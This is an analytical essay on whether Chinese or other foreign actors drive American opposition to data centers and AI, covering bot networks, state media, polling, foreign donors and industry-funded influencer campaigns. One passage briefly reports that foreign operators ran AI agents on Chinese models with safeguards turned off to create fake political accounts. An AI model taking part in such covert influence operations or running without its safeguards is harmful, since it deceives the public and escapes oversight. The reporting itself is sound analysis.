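Linvill also recognized some of the posts from OpenAI's June report and called the two cases "very, very clearly connected". Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center* also notes that the same illustrations appear in both. X had therefore mostly described a campaign that was already public, so its announcement is not independent confirmation of a second one. The announcement drew 3.2 million views, so the cartoons probably first reached a large audience when X exposed them.

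Renée DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* is the most useful assessment of the episode. DiResta helped run the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns before it closed, so she has an interest in such work being valued. She supported removing the accounts because fake networks can gain credibility if nobody stops them. But she warned that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact" and that politicians were already inflating 200 accounts opposed to data centers into 200,000.

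For comparison, she used six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterm elections. Twitter gave the data to outside researchers, who could count the results. The networks produced 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 (84%) received no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements, so a few posts did reach people. Outsiders can't make the same count for the accounts X announced in August, because X released no data. X's owner, Elon Musk, also runs an AI business that depends on data centers.

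### What other monitors found

Graphika, a company that tracks social media, spent a year following opposition to data centers on Facebook, Bluesky, TikTok and other platforms. In June its analyst Dina Sadek told WIRED (*China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*) that it had "not yet seen evidence of organized or scaled influence operations" by foreign actors, with two exceptions. One was a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that commented on many social issues and occasionally mentioned American technology companies. The other was a group of Facebook pages that attacked data centers with AI-made pictures, often run from Bangladesh and possibly only for money. Sadek said Americans were leading the conversation.

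In July another company, Alethea, reached a more alarming conclusion from partly the same material. *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) reported coordinated campaigns by Russia, China and, to a lesser extent, Iran between January and June. It described openly published state media, covert fabrication, and mass-produced AI content, including the Bangladeshi pages, and warned that together these create the conditions for "material disruption" to building projects.

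Much of Alethea's evidence has little to do with covert Chinese influence on Americans. The clearest fabrications it cites come from Storm-1516, a Russian operation that imitated the websites of TechCrunch and Gizmodo to spread false stories about a data center in Armenia. One story warned of a magnitude 7.4 earthquake within 35 days. Alethea relied on OpenAI's case for its evidence of hidden Chinese accounts. The company sells protection against such threats, but when a critic asked about results, it answered candidly: "The analysis does not attempt to measure impact. To suggest so would be dishonest" (Richards 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*).

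One of the Bangladeshi pages, "Indiana Life", had 44,000 followers, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*. Pro-AI groups gave Axios that page, along with accounts based in South Asia, Africa and Poland, as examples of a barrage they blamed on China, its proxies and countries in its sphere of influence. The groups admitted that they could not say precisely how many posts came from China or its proxies. None of the example accounts was located in China, and a foreign location is poor evidence of a foreign government's involvement when angry posts about American towns can earn advertising money.

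### What state media publish openly

China and Russia also criticize American data centers openly, through state media. Alethea counted roughly 700 mentions of the subject in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media over six months, about four a day. RT, the Russian broadcaster, ran a segment on communities that "take the fight to high-tech data centers". Alethea found about 46 Chinese articles, fewer than two a week, which contrasted China's success in building computing power with American failure. Linvill likewise told NPR that Chinese state media seemed much more interested in promoting Chinese data centers than in attacking American ones.

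The criticism mostly repeats what Americans have written. In October 2025 CGTN blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for a jump in power prices, and in March 2026 China Daily ran a similar article about rising bills. The Bitcoin Policy Institute cites both as propaganda. Richards traced Chinese coverage of household costs to Reuters, the Brookings Institution and the New York Times. Pro-Russian accounts reposted heat-camera footage that PBS, the American public broadcaster, had filmed. Alethea agreed that foreign actors often don't invent falsehoods, probably because they don't need to.

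Someone who reads a complaint in China Daily can find out who owns the paper and discount the complaint accordingly. Readers can't do that with a cartoon from an account posing as a mother in Maryland, and the account also misleads them about how many Americans share its view. That deception is a good reason to remove the account even when everything it posts is true.

That reason doesn't apply to China Daily. Its main fault is selective reporting. A state newspaper can report every blackout in America and none in China, and readers can allow for this once they know who owns it. Removing its articles would deny Americans very little, because they can read the same facts in Reuters, but it also wouldn't make those facts less persuasive. However, when a clip loses its label as people repost it, open propaganda works much like a hidden account, though the person sharing it may be an American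 who simply agrees with it.

### Polls and the search for an effect

American opinion about data centers has changed quickly. Heatmap, a climate news outlet, found registered voters evenly split in August 2025 on having a data center nearby. By May 2026, support had fallen to 21% and opposition had reached 71%, as Masley noted. Gallup also found 71% opposed, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans (Roth 2026, *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*). Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant near them. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61% opposed new data centers in their area, 12 points more than in February and March.

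The fake accounts were active in January, during the large shift Heatmap found, so the dates alone don't rule them out as a cause. Their lack of readers is much stronger evidence against them. Opposition in the Pennsylvania surveys also kept climbing for months after the posts Linvill found had stopped. Other causes are easy to see. By February, electricity prices had risen 6.9% in a year, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate cited by Engadget, and very large buildings were going up near people's homes.

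Politicians who have turned against data centers give local reasons. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze data center construction in the state in August. He said China was trying to influence the debate but that his decision had "nothing to do with China" and came from listening to Texans. A governor would be unlikely to admit to foreign influence, but Texans were objecting to data centers, and Abbott also said demand for power was five times what the state could supply.

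Ben Green of the University of Michigan made a broader argument to Fortune, quoted in Ford School's *Green* (2026). If China could change American opinion on this scale, he said, it would probably use that power on other issues too. This is a reasonable objection to treating China as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out a small contribution. Polls couldn't detect an effect of, say, a tenth of a percentage point, because that is smaller than their sampling error.

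Measuring a small effect requires knowing what particular people saw. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) came close to establishing this for the 2016 presidential election. The Internet Research Agency was a Russian company that ran fake American accounts. The researchers surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans more than once during the election campaign and linked their answers to the accounts they followed on Twitter, which let the researchers compare how opinions changed among people with much, little or no exposure to Russian posts.

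One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts. The most exposed users were mostly strong Republicans, who had less room to move towards Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed had about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

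This was not an experiment, and the researchers couldn't confirm that people read the posts in their feeds. They also couldn't measure exposure on Facebook or the effect of the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked, so Russia may have influenced the election in other ways. Still, the comparison suggests that the data center accounts probably had little effect on opinion. The Russian accounts reached many real people week after week without a measurable change in their opinions, and the Chinese accounts that Linvill found reached almost nobody.

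### Operations that nobody has caught

Someone who still suspects China could object that these findings set only a lower limit on the extent of Chinese operations. Investigators count only the operations they catch, and competent operators would be harder to catch than those who use an American company's model to edit their work reports. OpenAI acknowledges that it can see only what people do with its own models, and it reports that Chinese strategy for such operations favors open-weight models run on local machines. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose draft report mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere.

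The tools are also improving. In October, American officials said that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to open fake accounts and fill them with posts about politics and current events. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) reports that the agents ran on Chinese models, usually with the safeguards turned off. The officials called these campaigns crude. Two Six Technologies, a security contractor, describes in *More sophistication, less slop* how Russian and Chinese accounts are behaving more like real people to escape detection. Operators whose test failed in January could therefore learn from it and improve. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, agreed that AI can raise the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but considered it an open question whether they influence public opinion.

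China has attacked foreign industrial projects in this way before. In 2022 a network of fake accounts known as Spamouflage or Dragonbridge targeted Lynas, an Australian company that planned to process rare earths in Texas. These metals are essential for magnets and electronics, and China dominates the supply. The network later attacked a Canadian company, Appia, and an American one, USA Rare Earth, after announcements of new production in North America. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant both concluded that the aim was to damage China's competitors. OpenAI pointed out that Beijing had listed rare earths as a priority in its 2021 Five-Year Plan, much as it now prioritizes AI.

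The precedent makes it more believable that someone in China chose data centers deliberately. It also shows that a network may move from one company to another, so a single failure doesn't mean the operators have given up. But OpenAI cites it as evidence of what such operators want, and does not claim that the rare earths campaign changed anyone's mind or stopped a factory. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) calls data centers a "ripe topic" for foreign interference, which is a good reason to keep watching for fake networks and remove them while they are small.

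Undetected fake accounts are unlikely to have moved national opinion by tens of points, because they would have had to reach millions of Americans, and posts that popular are hard to hide. Graphika and Linvill both examined the public conversation and found it full of real Americans. Secret payments to genuine influencers would be harder to spot, because the accounts would be authentic. Linvill said he couldn't rule that out, but he saw little need for it when so many people already opposed data centers without being paid.

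### How much of this concerns AI safety?

Almost none of the Chinese material that OpenAI and X described was about AI safety. The "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts complained about electricity bills, and the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts complained about American dominance. The related claims about stolen ChatGPT data were an attack on one company's privacy record. The posts X displayed were about power prices and the grid. Neither OpenAI nor X described a hidden Chinese account that warned of losing control over AI, asked for a pause in training powerful models, or promoted an AI safety organisation.

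The closest examples come from media that published under their own names. Alethea mentions a Chinese state outlet that published satellite pictures of a data center in Gainesville, Virginia, and wrote that AI development threatened Americans' physical and financial well-being. Richards notes that Iranian media portrayed American construction as part of a reckless race between great powers. A worried AI researcher might say something similar about the race, but both examples are still coverage of buildings.

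Prominent people have nevertheless extended the accusation from data centers to AI safety. Siegel (2026) collected several cases in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, without judging whether the accusations were true. Jacob Coxon posted a widely read warning when he resigned from Anthropic in September, and Musk called it a "psy-op", military slang for psychological manipulation. David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that the campaign to slow AI must be artificial because China has no "doomer" groups asking for a pause.

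Sacks's observation about China is partly right, although both Chinese guests at Sanders's panel had backed a call to halt superintelligence. But the observation is weak evidence about Americans, because the Chinese government restricts independent campaigning on almost every subject. China would have few groups demanding a pause whether or not Beijing secretly encouraged such groups in the United States.

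## Does foreign money direct American opposition to AI?

A foreign government that wanted to slow American AI would probably do better to pay real American organisations than to run fake accounts, because organisations have members, staff and access to lawmakers. In two reports published in May and June 2026, Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute argued that foreign donors and a financier close to Beijing support much of the organised opposition to data centers. Few people dispute the payments, most of which he found in public records, but there is disagreement about what the money bought.

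### The case for foreign influence

Lyman's strongest evidence concerns Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai who sold his software consultancy in 2017 for a reported $785 million. Between 2017 and 2023, organisations he controlled moved about $278 million into six American nonprofits. These include CodePink, an antiwar group that his wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded, and Tricontinental, a Marxist research institute. The New York Times reported in 2023 that groups in this network took positions close to the Chinese government's, shared staff and offices, and reposted each other's work hundreds of times. Even Masley, who doubts that China has had much effect on the data center debate, accepts that the network is aligned with the CCP. He notes that Singham shares an office with a Chinese media company and attended a party workshop on promoting the CCP abroad.

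The network has also written about AI. Since 2021, Tricontinental has criticized American limits on chip sales to China. In January 2026, CodePink denounced two Meta data center projects, in Louisiana and Wyoming, as part of "the new Cold War on China".

Lyman's other big donors are European. Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire who has lived in Wyoming for decades, has given roughly $700 million to American nonprofits through two organisations he founded. The Geneva-based Oak Foundation, set up by the British businessman Alan Parker, gave more than $750 million to over 150 American groups in the decade to 2024. US law bars foreigners from giving to candidates but lets them give to nonprofits that campaign on issues.

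Lyman accepts that many Americans sincerely dislike data centers, but argues that well-funded organisers can turn scattered complaints into a moratorium. On his account, Beijing benefits even if it asked for nothing, and townspeople deserve to know who pays the organisers.

### What the $39 million was for

In April, the American Energy Institute, a nonprofit that promotes fossil fuels, produced the most quoted figure. It searched tax filings, annual reports and grant databases and found that 12 groups opposing data centers had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. *Some Claim Foreign 'Dark Money' Is Funding Anti-Data Center Sentiment Across U.S* (Jean, 2026), an article for a Wyoming news site, quotes the institute as calling this "a coordinated campaign being financed by foreign donors". The institute was called the Texas Natural Gas Foundation until 2023, according to DeSmog's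 *American Energy Institute (AEI)*. It is not neutral, because data centers are a growing market for gas.

According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show*, Oak gave about $18.4 million to four groups, and Wyss gave about $14 million to four others. The remaining $7 million, roughly, came from two climate foundations, one Danish and one British, and from Chris Hohn, a British hedge fund manager. The Free Beacon named Wyss as the chief donor, but by its own figures Oak gave the most. The recipients include Indivisible, the Sierra Club, Greenpeace USA and 350.org, which all existed long before the disputes over AI data centers.

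The $39 million includes all the money these donors gave the groups, for any purpose. Masley checked the records and found that most of the giving was spread over ten years or more, so much of it came before the AI building boom. Nobody has shown how much of the money, if any, paid for work against data centers. When Fox News covered a similar count by another advocacy group, Power the Future, it noted that the donors' intentions were unclear.

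The Wyss Foundation told the Washington Free Beacon that it "was not involved" in the groups' call for a moratorium, and told Fox News that its grants were for "completely unrelated issues". The foundation has an interest in saying so, and a grant for one purpose can free a group's other money for another. But any gift can do that, so the foreign share of a group's budget is what matters, and the $39 million total doesn't show it. The Sierra Club, for example, received about $2.1 million from Wyss over the whole period and spends more than $100 million a year.

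The link to China is weaker still, because none of the listed donors is Chinese. Lyman connects Oak to Beijing through its grants for work on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme to build ports, railways and power stations abroad. Masley traced one of them, a $1 million grant in 2018 to make the programme "greener", so in that case a European foundation was paying to change what China did. A letter published by the Nebraska Attorney General's Office alleges "documented ties to the Chinese Communist Party" at Hohn's main foundation. Even if that is right, Hohn accounts for only $200,000 of the $39 million, about half of one percent.

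In the opinion article *Foreign cash is sabotaging America in AI race against China*, Jason Isaac, who founded the American Energy Institute, described the opposition as serving China. He warned that China would build whatever foreign-funded activists stopped Americans from building. That may be a consequence of blocking data centers, but it doesn't explain why a Swiss or Danish climate donor gave money. The argument that a rival gains when Americans slow down applies to China but only weakly to Denmark.

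### From a Wyss grant to the Sanders bill

The "cleanest single chain in the public record", according to Lyman, starts with a grant from the Wyss Foundation and ends with Sanders's data center moratorium bill.

The foundation's own list for 2024 confirms the grant of $1,255,000 to the Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund. This is the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform, which grew out of the 2008 financial crisis and mainly campaigns for stricter rules on banks and investors. Lyman does not say what the grant was for. The Free Beacon puts Wyss's total giving to Americans for Financial Reform at $4,382,000, which looks more like long-standing support than payment for a particular favor.

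On December 8, 2025, Americans for Financial Reform signed a letter that asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers. This is also certain, but only the order of events suggests that the grant led to the signature. The story has been retold with fewer caveats over time. *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's interactive guide to both reports, says the group received the grant and "then signed" the letter, and it treats the charity and its lobbying partner as one recipient. The two are close enough that separating them wouldn't clear Wyss of paying for the signature. But showing that he did pay for it would take different evidence, such as a grant for work on AI or a sudden change in the group's position after the money arrived.

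The environmental group Food & Water Watch organised the letter, and more than 230 groups signed it, which cost them nothing. The Free Beacon names 11 signatories with foreign donors, or about one in 20. Others may have received foreign gifts that nobody has counted, but without those 11 the letter to Congress would still have had some 220 signatories. Lyman offers no evidence that Wyss or Americans for Financial Reform drafted the text or recruited other groups.

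Masley checked the full list of 231 organisations for ties to Singham's network and found two loose ones. The Institute for Policy Studies thanked Singham as a donor in 2015 and has had Evans as a trustee. Progressive Democrats of America has another CodePink founder on its advisory board.

The letter probably did influence the bill. Their demands are similar, and Sanders first called for a moratorium in December, after the letter came out. Sympathetic legislators often adopt advocacy groups' ideas. Lyman finds it suspicious that only 107 days passed between the letter and the bill, and writes that such "efficiency" typically distinguishes coordinated advocacy from spontaneous protest. Food & Water Watch did coordinate the letter, which had 230 signatories, but it did so publicly. Three and a half months is also plenty of time for Senate staff to write a bill without foreign help.

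No payment connects any of this to the panel at the Capitol. As Masley points out, Lyman doesn't explain how Sanders chose the two Chinese guests.

### Receiving money and taking orders

A group can take a donor's money, share his view of data centers, or plan a campaign with him without taking direction from him, and each of these relationships needs its own evidence. A tax filing is enough to prove a payment, and published articles can prove a shared view. Proving coordination takes something like emails, meetings or shared drafts. Proving direction takes a request or an instruction, and some reason to think the group would otherwise have acted differently.

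Lyman has many tax filings and articles, but his evidence of coordination on AI is mostly timing. On March 27, 2026, Tricontinental published an article about China overcoming American technology limits. The same day, another outlet in the network, Peoples Dispatch, attacked Anthropic's Claude and a Palantir military system over the war in Iran. The Times had established that the outlets cooperate, so a joint publishing schedule would not be surprising. But the two articles had different subjects, and neither was mainly about stopping data centers.

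Lyman's best evidence of direction by Beijing comes from India. In 2024 the Delhi police filed a chargesheet in a case against NewsClick, an Indian outlet in Singham's network, and described the Chinese government as the network's "ultimate paymaster". Lyman later writes that the Indian payments were "judicially identified" as Chinese. That is an overstatement, because a chargesheet sets out police accusations before any court has ruled on them. Singham's own fortune may also be large enough to explain his gifts. None of this shows that Singham ignores Beijing's wishes, and investigators in Washington are still looking into the network. If they found an instruction from a Chinese official to campaign against data centers, Lyman's case would be much stronger.

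Lyman leaves the question of formal coordination to investigators but argues that state media, Singham's groups and the European foundations have already converged "on a single policy outcome". But groups with separate motives can converge without coordinating. Climate groups object to AI's emissions, and Marxist groups object to the companies and their military contracts. The groups also don't agree on everything, since Tricontinental wants Washington to drop the chip controls that the Sanders bill would tighten.

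Money can matter even when donors give no orders, because it helps people who already agree with them hire staff and rent offices. For this reason, Lyman's second report, in which he examines what organisers on the ground achieved, is more interesting than his first.

### Does Singham fund the party?

The second report, "The Singham Ground Game", published on June 29, is about the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small Marxist party that won 167,772 votes in the 2024 presidential election. Lyman found PSL chapters in 21 campaigns against data centers across 14 states. Members knocked on doors, gathered signatures and filled council chambers. Ten of the campaigns ended in a local moratorium, one in a permanent ban, and four with a project rejected or withdrawn.

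The title implies that this is Singham's operation, and Feedbagel's summary of the report, *Foreign-Linked Political Group Campaigns Against American AI Data Centers Across 14 States* (2026), calls the party his "political arm". But the party doesn't disclose its general funding, and Masley found no proof in the report that Singham pays for it. Lyman documents that several of the party's leaders also run nonprofits that Singham funds.

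An overlap doesn't establish who controls whom. PSL was founded in 2004, well before Singham built his network. Lyman relies partly on James "Fergie" Chambers, a wealthy Marxist who used to organise alongside Singham. Chambers says the party controls the People's Forum and BreakThrough News, two of the nonprofits in the network. If he is right, Singham may be funding a movement that already had its own leaders and aims. His money could still help the party indirectly, for instance by paying the salaries of people who spend their evenings on party work. Whether it does is a guess until someone sees the accounts, but such help would support PSL's existing politics.

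It is easy to confuse funding PSL with funding groups that share leaders with it. Masley's August 8 article listed PSL among the fringe groups being funded. By August 23, Masley had changed the passage to say that a CCP-aligned billionaire funds groups whose leadership overlaps with PSL's.

### Who stopped $23.6 billion of projects?

Lyman calculates that these campaigns delayed, shrank or blocked about $23.6 billion of investment. A Wisconsin radio station, WSAU, soon reported that PSL itself "has delayed, blocked, or reduced" that much. The institute's wording is more careful, since it counts campaigns in which PSL was a "critical mobilizer". Its guide gives a value for only five of the projects in the total.

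| Project | Value | Opponents, according to the institute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeForest, Wisconsin | $12 billion | A local residents' group, with PSL's support | Village found the project "not feasible" and the developer withdrew |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | $5 billion | PSL's Washington-area chapter led | County paused permits, then passed a two-year moratorium |
| Tucson, Arizona | $3.6 billion | A local coalition, the city's Democratic Socialists and PSL | Council voted no, 7–0, and the project moved outside the city |
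| Chandler, Arizona | $2 billion | Two PSL chapters turned out residents | Council refused rezoning, 7–0 |
| Franklin Township, Indiana | $1 billion | A residents' group led and PSL amplified it | Google withdrew just before a vote |

DeForest makes up half the total. Masley reports that ordinary residents led the campaign there, and that the village turned against the project after Wisconsin Watch, a news organisation, exposed the secrecy agreements behind it. The developer had also offered the community fairly little. ChinaTalk's *Blaming China for Datacenter NIMBYism Is Cope* compares its $50 million commitment with the local school district's annual budget of $45 million, and estimates that doubling the school budget would have cost about 1.5% of the project's revenue. Residents who expected noise and higher bills had their own reasons to think this was a poor deal, without a Marxist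 party persuading them.

In Franklin Township, where the institute says residents led, at least 17 council members had already promised to vote no. Without those two projects, the total falls to $10.6 billion. The Tucson project is going ahead on county land, so the campaign only delayed it. Excluding it too leaves $7 billion, less than a third of the headline figure.

Prince George's County is a much better case for Lyman. The local public radio station described PSL as leading the fight, its petition drew more than 20,000 signatures, and hundreds of people came to its rallies before the county executive paused permits. Masley agrees that the party mattered there. PSL also did a lot of the work in Charlotte, North Carolina, where members went door to door before the council voted 11–0 for a 150-day pause. So a small, disciplined group can help stop a very large project, which should worry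 anyone who thinks Beijing influences the group.

Elsewhere, PSL's contribution is hard to separate from that of others. In Monterey Park, California, PSL was one of six partners in a coalition, and about 86% of voters approved the ban. In Prichard, Alabama, the institute names two other organisations as leading the opposition. In Cleveland, the party posted "WE WON" after the mayor's office refused a permit because the project had failed a zoning review.

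A fair test would compare towns where PSL campaigned with similar towns where it didn't. Lyman started from campaigns the party had joined, which can't show what would have happened without it. Masley recalls seeing PSL at nearly every large protest he attended in Washington, whatever the cause. A party that joins so many protests will be present at many victories it didn't bring about. The institute itself counted at least 54 moratoriums passed by American towns and counties by mid-May, and many of those places had no recorded PSL campaign. Data Center Watch, a research firm cited by the Free Beacon, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $152 billion of projects in 2025.

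### What happened when reporters checked

The most specific accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality who wants to build an enormous data center in Box Elder County, Utah. In May he said on Fox News that his team had found two "cells" in the state working for the Chinese government: Alliance for a Better Utah, a progressive nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a firm that advises Democratic candidates.

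NPR checked the Alliance's tax filings for the report carried by Michigan Public. They showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in each of the previous ten years. That is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's allegation, as the Alliance's communications director describes it, that the group had received millions of dollars from the CCP. A partner at Elevate said that nobody paid the firm to post about the project, "let alone any foreign government". According to Masley, O'Leary admitted on June 25 that he had "no evidence" of Chinese funding for either organisation or for the people he had named. Fox News broadcast a correction, and all but one of those he had named sued him for defamation.

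O'Leary's retraction doesn't refute Lyman, who worked from records and made different claims. But NPR found little direct evidence in Lyman's first report that a coordinated campaign existed or was having much effect. Several of the groups he named told the Washington Post that they had no Chinese funding or involvement. Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, told WIRED that Lyman's examples did not resemble the Chinese influence campaigns that researchers have documented.

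Some people who suspect foreign money have a reasonable complaint about secrecy. Jean describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in Cheyenne, Wyoming, that read "NO MORE DATA CENTERS" and listed "Citizens of Wyoming" as its sponsor. Betsey Hale, who heads the local economic development organisation, couldn't find a group of that name. The advertisement should have identified its funder, but the missing name isn't evidence that the funder was foreign. Anyone could have paid for it, including a neighbor worried about the water supply. Heather Madrid, who was collecting signatures for a local moratorium, said of the suggestion of foreign involvement, "We're being treated like we're stupid."

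### Foreign money in AI safety

Nearly all the money described so far went to environmental, antiwar or left-wing groups. AI safety organisations have foreign donors too. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded, received a huge cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, the Canadian programmer who helped create Ethereum. The best-known official complaint about foreign influence in AI safety concerned Britain.

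In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked the attorney general to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, should have registered under FARA as a foreign agent. He objected to Europeans trying to bring heavy regulation of AI to the United States. That month the centre was helping the British government's AI Safety Institute to hold a conference in San Francisco. Cruz could therefore point to a working relationship with a foreign government on AI, which Lyman's Wyss chain lacks. But an organisation can cooperate with a government without taking direction from it, and Britain is a close ally with no obvious wish to see China overtake the United States. If British researchers are as suspect as Chinese ones, the objection is to foreigners in general and doesn't depend on whether their country is a rival.

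Some of the advocates under suspicion also support the policies Beijing likes least. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that lobbies for AI safeguards, backed the Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill meant to stop the smuggling of advanced American chips to China. Its Senate sponsor, Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, later asked the Justice Department to investigate Singham. Dario Amodei's proposal for a slowdown also kept the chip controls. A Chinese operation would have little reason to promote people who want to cut off China's supply of chips. But not everyone worried about AI favors those controls, so this clears only particular groups.

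### The industry's own campaign

American companies and investors have also paid people to influence opinion about AI without telling the audience. Build American AI is a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the industry. When the nonprofit launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it would promote federal regulation of AI over state laws. The fund's backers include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). An arm of the fund spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for a Texas congressional candidate. The advertisement praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" and never mentioned AI.

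In April 2026 a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI on behalf of Build American AI. WIRED exposed the campaign, and *The Influence Machine*, published in the newsletter itbb, gives details. The agency looked for women who made videos about family life and had left-leaning audiences. Sample scripts warned that China was stealing American jobs, and one ended with "I'm Team USA!!!" Viewers would have thought they were hearing a mother's own opinion.

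A second investigation makes Lyman's standard harder to apply. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to share articles favorable to the AI industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", while others defended selling American chips to China. One of the few posts that disclosed its sponsor named Build American AI. (Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that is critical of AI companies.)

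Beijing also wants Americans to sell it chips. If agreeing with Beijing on a policy were a sign of Chinese influence, these posts would be more suspicious than a letter about data centers. A simpler explanation for the posts is that Nvidia makes money by selling chips. It is just as reasonable to think that environmental groups oppose data centers because they use a lot of power.

Praise from Chinese state media also doesn't show that Beijing directs an American group. Lyman treats the Chinese press's defense of CodePink as a sign that China uses the group. But in June, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) retold WIRED's story about Build American AI as proof that Americans exaggerate the threat from China, and that is no reason to think WIRED's reporter works for Beijing.

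Build American AI's donors are American, and they and their opponents have the same right to argue for their interests. But viewers need to know who is paying in either case, and a rule limited to foreign money would not have revealed who paid for the $5,000 videos. It might not cover Singham either, because he is a US citizen and, according to Fox News, moved his gifts through shell companies and a charitable fund at Goldman Sachs. Lyman's proposal to disclose foreign funding would apply more easily to Wyss and Oak, whose grants are already largely public, than to Singham, the donor who worries Lyman most.

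## Can advice from a rival state's experts be trusted?

Knowing who employs a speaker isn't enough to decide whether to believe him. The audience at the Capitol knew that Xue Lan and Zeng Yi held posts close to the Chinese state, but still had to decide how much weight to give their advice.

### Interest, independence and the platform

According to the argument from interest, China catches up if only the United States slows down, whereas neither country overtakes the other if both do. A Chinese government that thinks this way would be glad for Americans to hear that AI is dangerous whether or not it is, so a warning from someone who speaks for that government is weak evidence of danger. The speaker may still be sincere, because a state with thousands of scientists can find some who are already worried and give them institutes and committee seats without telling anyone what to say.

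The same talk can also have different effects in Washington and Beijing. A senator who hears a frightening talk can introduce a bill, and voters can press for it. A researcher who gives that talk in Beijing has no freely elected legislature to persuade, and has little authority compared with the security and industrial agencies. So even an appeal that asks both countries equally to slow down might slow only the United States.

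The second argument is that Xue may not be free to speak independently. Besides his posts as committee chair and State Council Counsellor, he sits on the standing committee of China's national association for science and technology, according to HKU's *The Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026*. His World Economic Forum profile, *Xue Lan*, lists these posts as "public service appointments". He could presumably lose them if he openly opposed government policy, so Americans can't tell which of his opinions he would drop if he had nothing to lose.

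An official platform makes both problems worse. Few congressional aides can judge an argument about controlling AI, and a senator's invitation suggests that somebody competent has already vetted the speaker. Laboratory evidence gives some reason to worry about credulity. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) reports an experiment in which a better-informed player sent a message to another player, who then chose an action. Receivers relied on the messages more than a fully calculating player would. However, senders were more truthful than theory predicts, so some of the extra trust was justified.

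### What can Chinese academics say?

A well-known example of the limits comes from Xue's own university, Tsinghua. In 2018 Xu Zhangrun, a law professor there, published an essay attacking the removal of term limits for China's president. Tsinghua suspended him in 2019 and dismissed him in 2020 after police had detained him for several days.

Chinese scholars clearly risk less by discussing AI safety than by discussing Xi Jinping's time in office. In Pekingnology's transcript of the panel, Xue says of China's system for regulating AI that "it still has weaknesses and problems here and there", and that governance always has to catch up with technology. Zeng went further by backing a halt to superintelligence, while China's planners want to explore pathways towards AGI. Chinese scholars can evidently say that AI is moving too fast and that the rules have gaps, at least if they speak in general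 terms and don't blame a particular official or company.

Chinese experts probably have much less freedom to discuss how the Communist Party itself uses AI. When Sanders asked about children's mental health, Xue said China had rules to make online information safe for children and for "social safety", and new ones to ensure that it is "accurate". He didn't mention that the authorities also use such rules to suppress political criticism, and Sanders didn't press him. A commenter on the transcript pointed out that nobody had raised the risk of a political elite using AI to make its rule permanent, and wanted to hear the Chinese view.

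Zeng has sometimes used the government's language. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute, he wrote in China Daily in 2022 that the world should build "a community with a shared future for mankind powered by AI", which adapts one of Xi's foreign-policy slogans. Neither guest used that slogan at the Capitol. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a scholar repeats such a phrase out of conviction or because an editor expects it. That uncertainty is a good reason to be cautious about anything he says on Chinese policy, but a weaker reason to doubt what he says about how AI systems behave.

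### Claims that anyone can check

Supporters of hearing from Chinese experts reply that the origin of a claim doesn't settle whether it is true. For example, Zeng told the panel that AI may never be provably "100% safe", because Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing had proved that mathematics has limits of this kind. A logician can assess that argument without knowing anything about Zeng. Gödel and Turing showed that no single procedure can answer every question of certain types. That doesn't rule out proving a particular system safe in a particular respect, so the argument is weaker than Zeng made it sound.

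The main warnings at the panel didn't depend on the Chinese guests, Xue and Zeng, either, and the discussion would have been more frightening without them. Tegmark said that completely unregulated development probably carried a risk "a lot higher than 20%" of ending civilization. Krueger put the risk above 50% if governments did nothing. Sanders quoted similar warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of Canada's best-known AI researchers. Xue and Zeng gave no figures, and Zeng openly disagreed with Krueger about the long run because he thought people might still teach a superintelligence to be "super altruistic".

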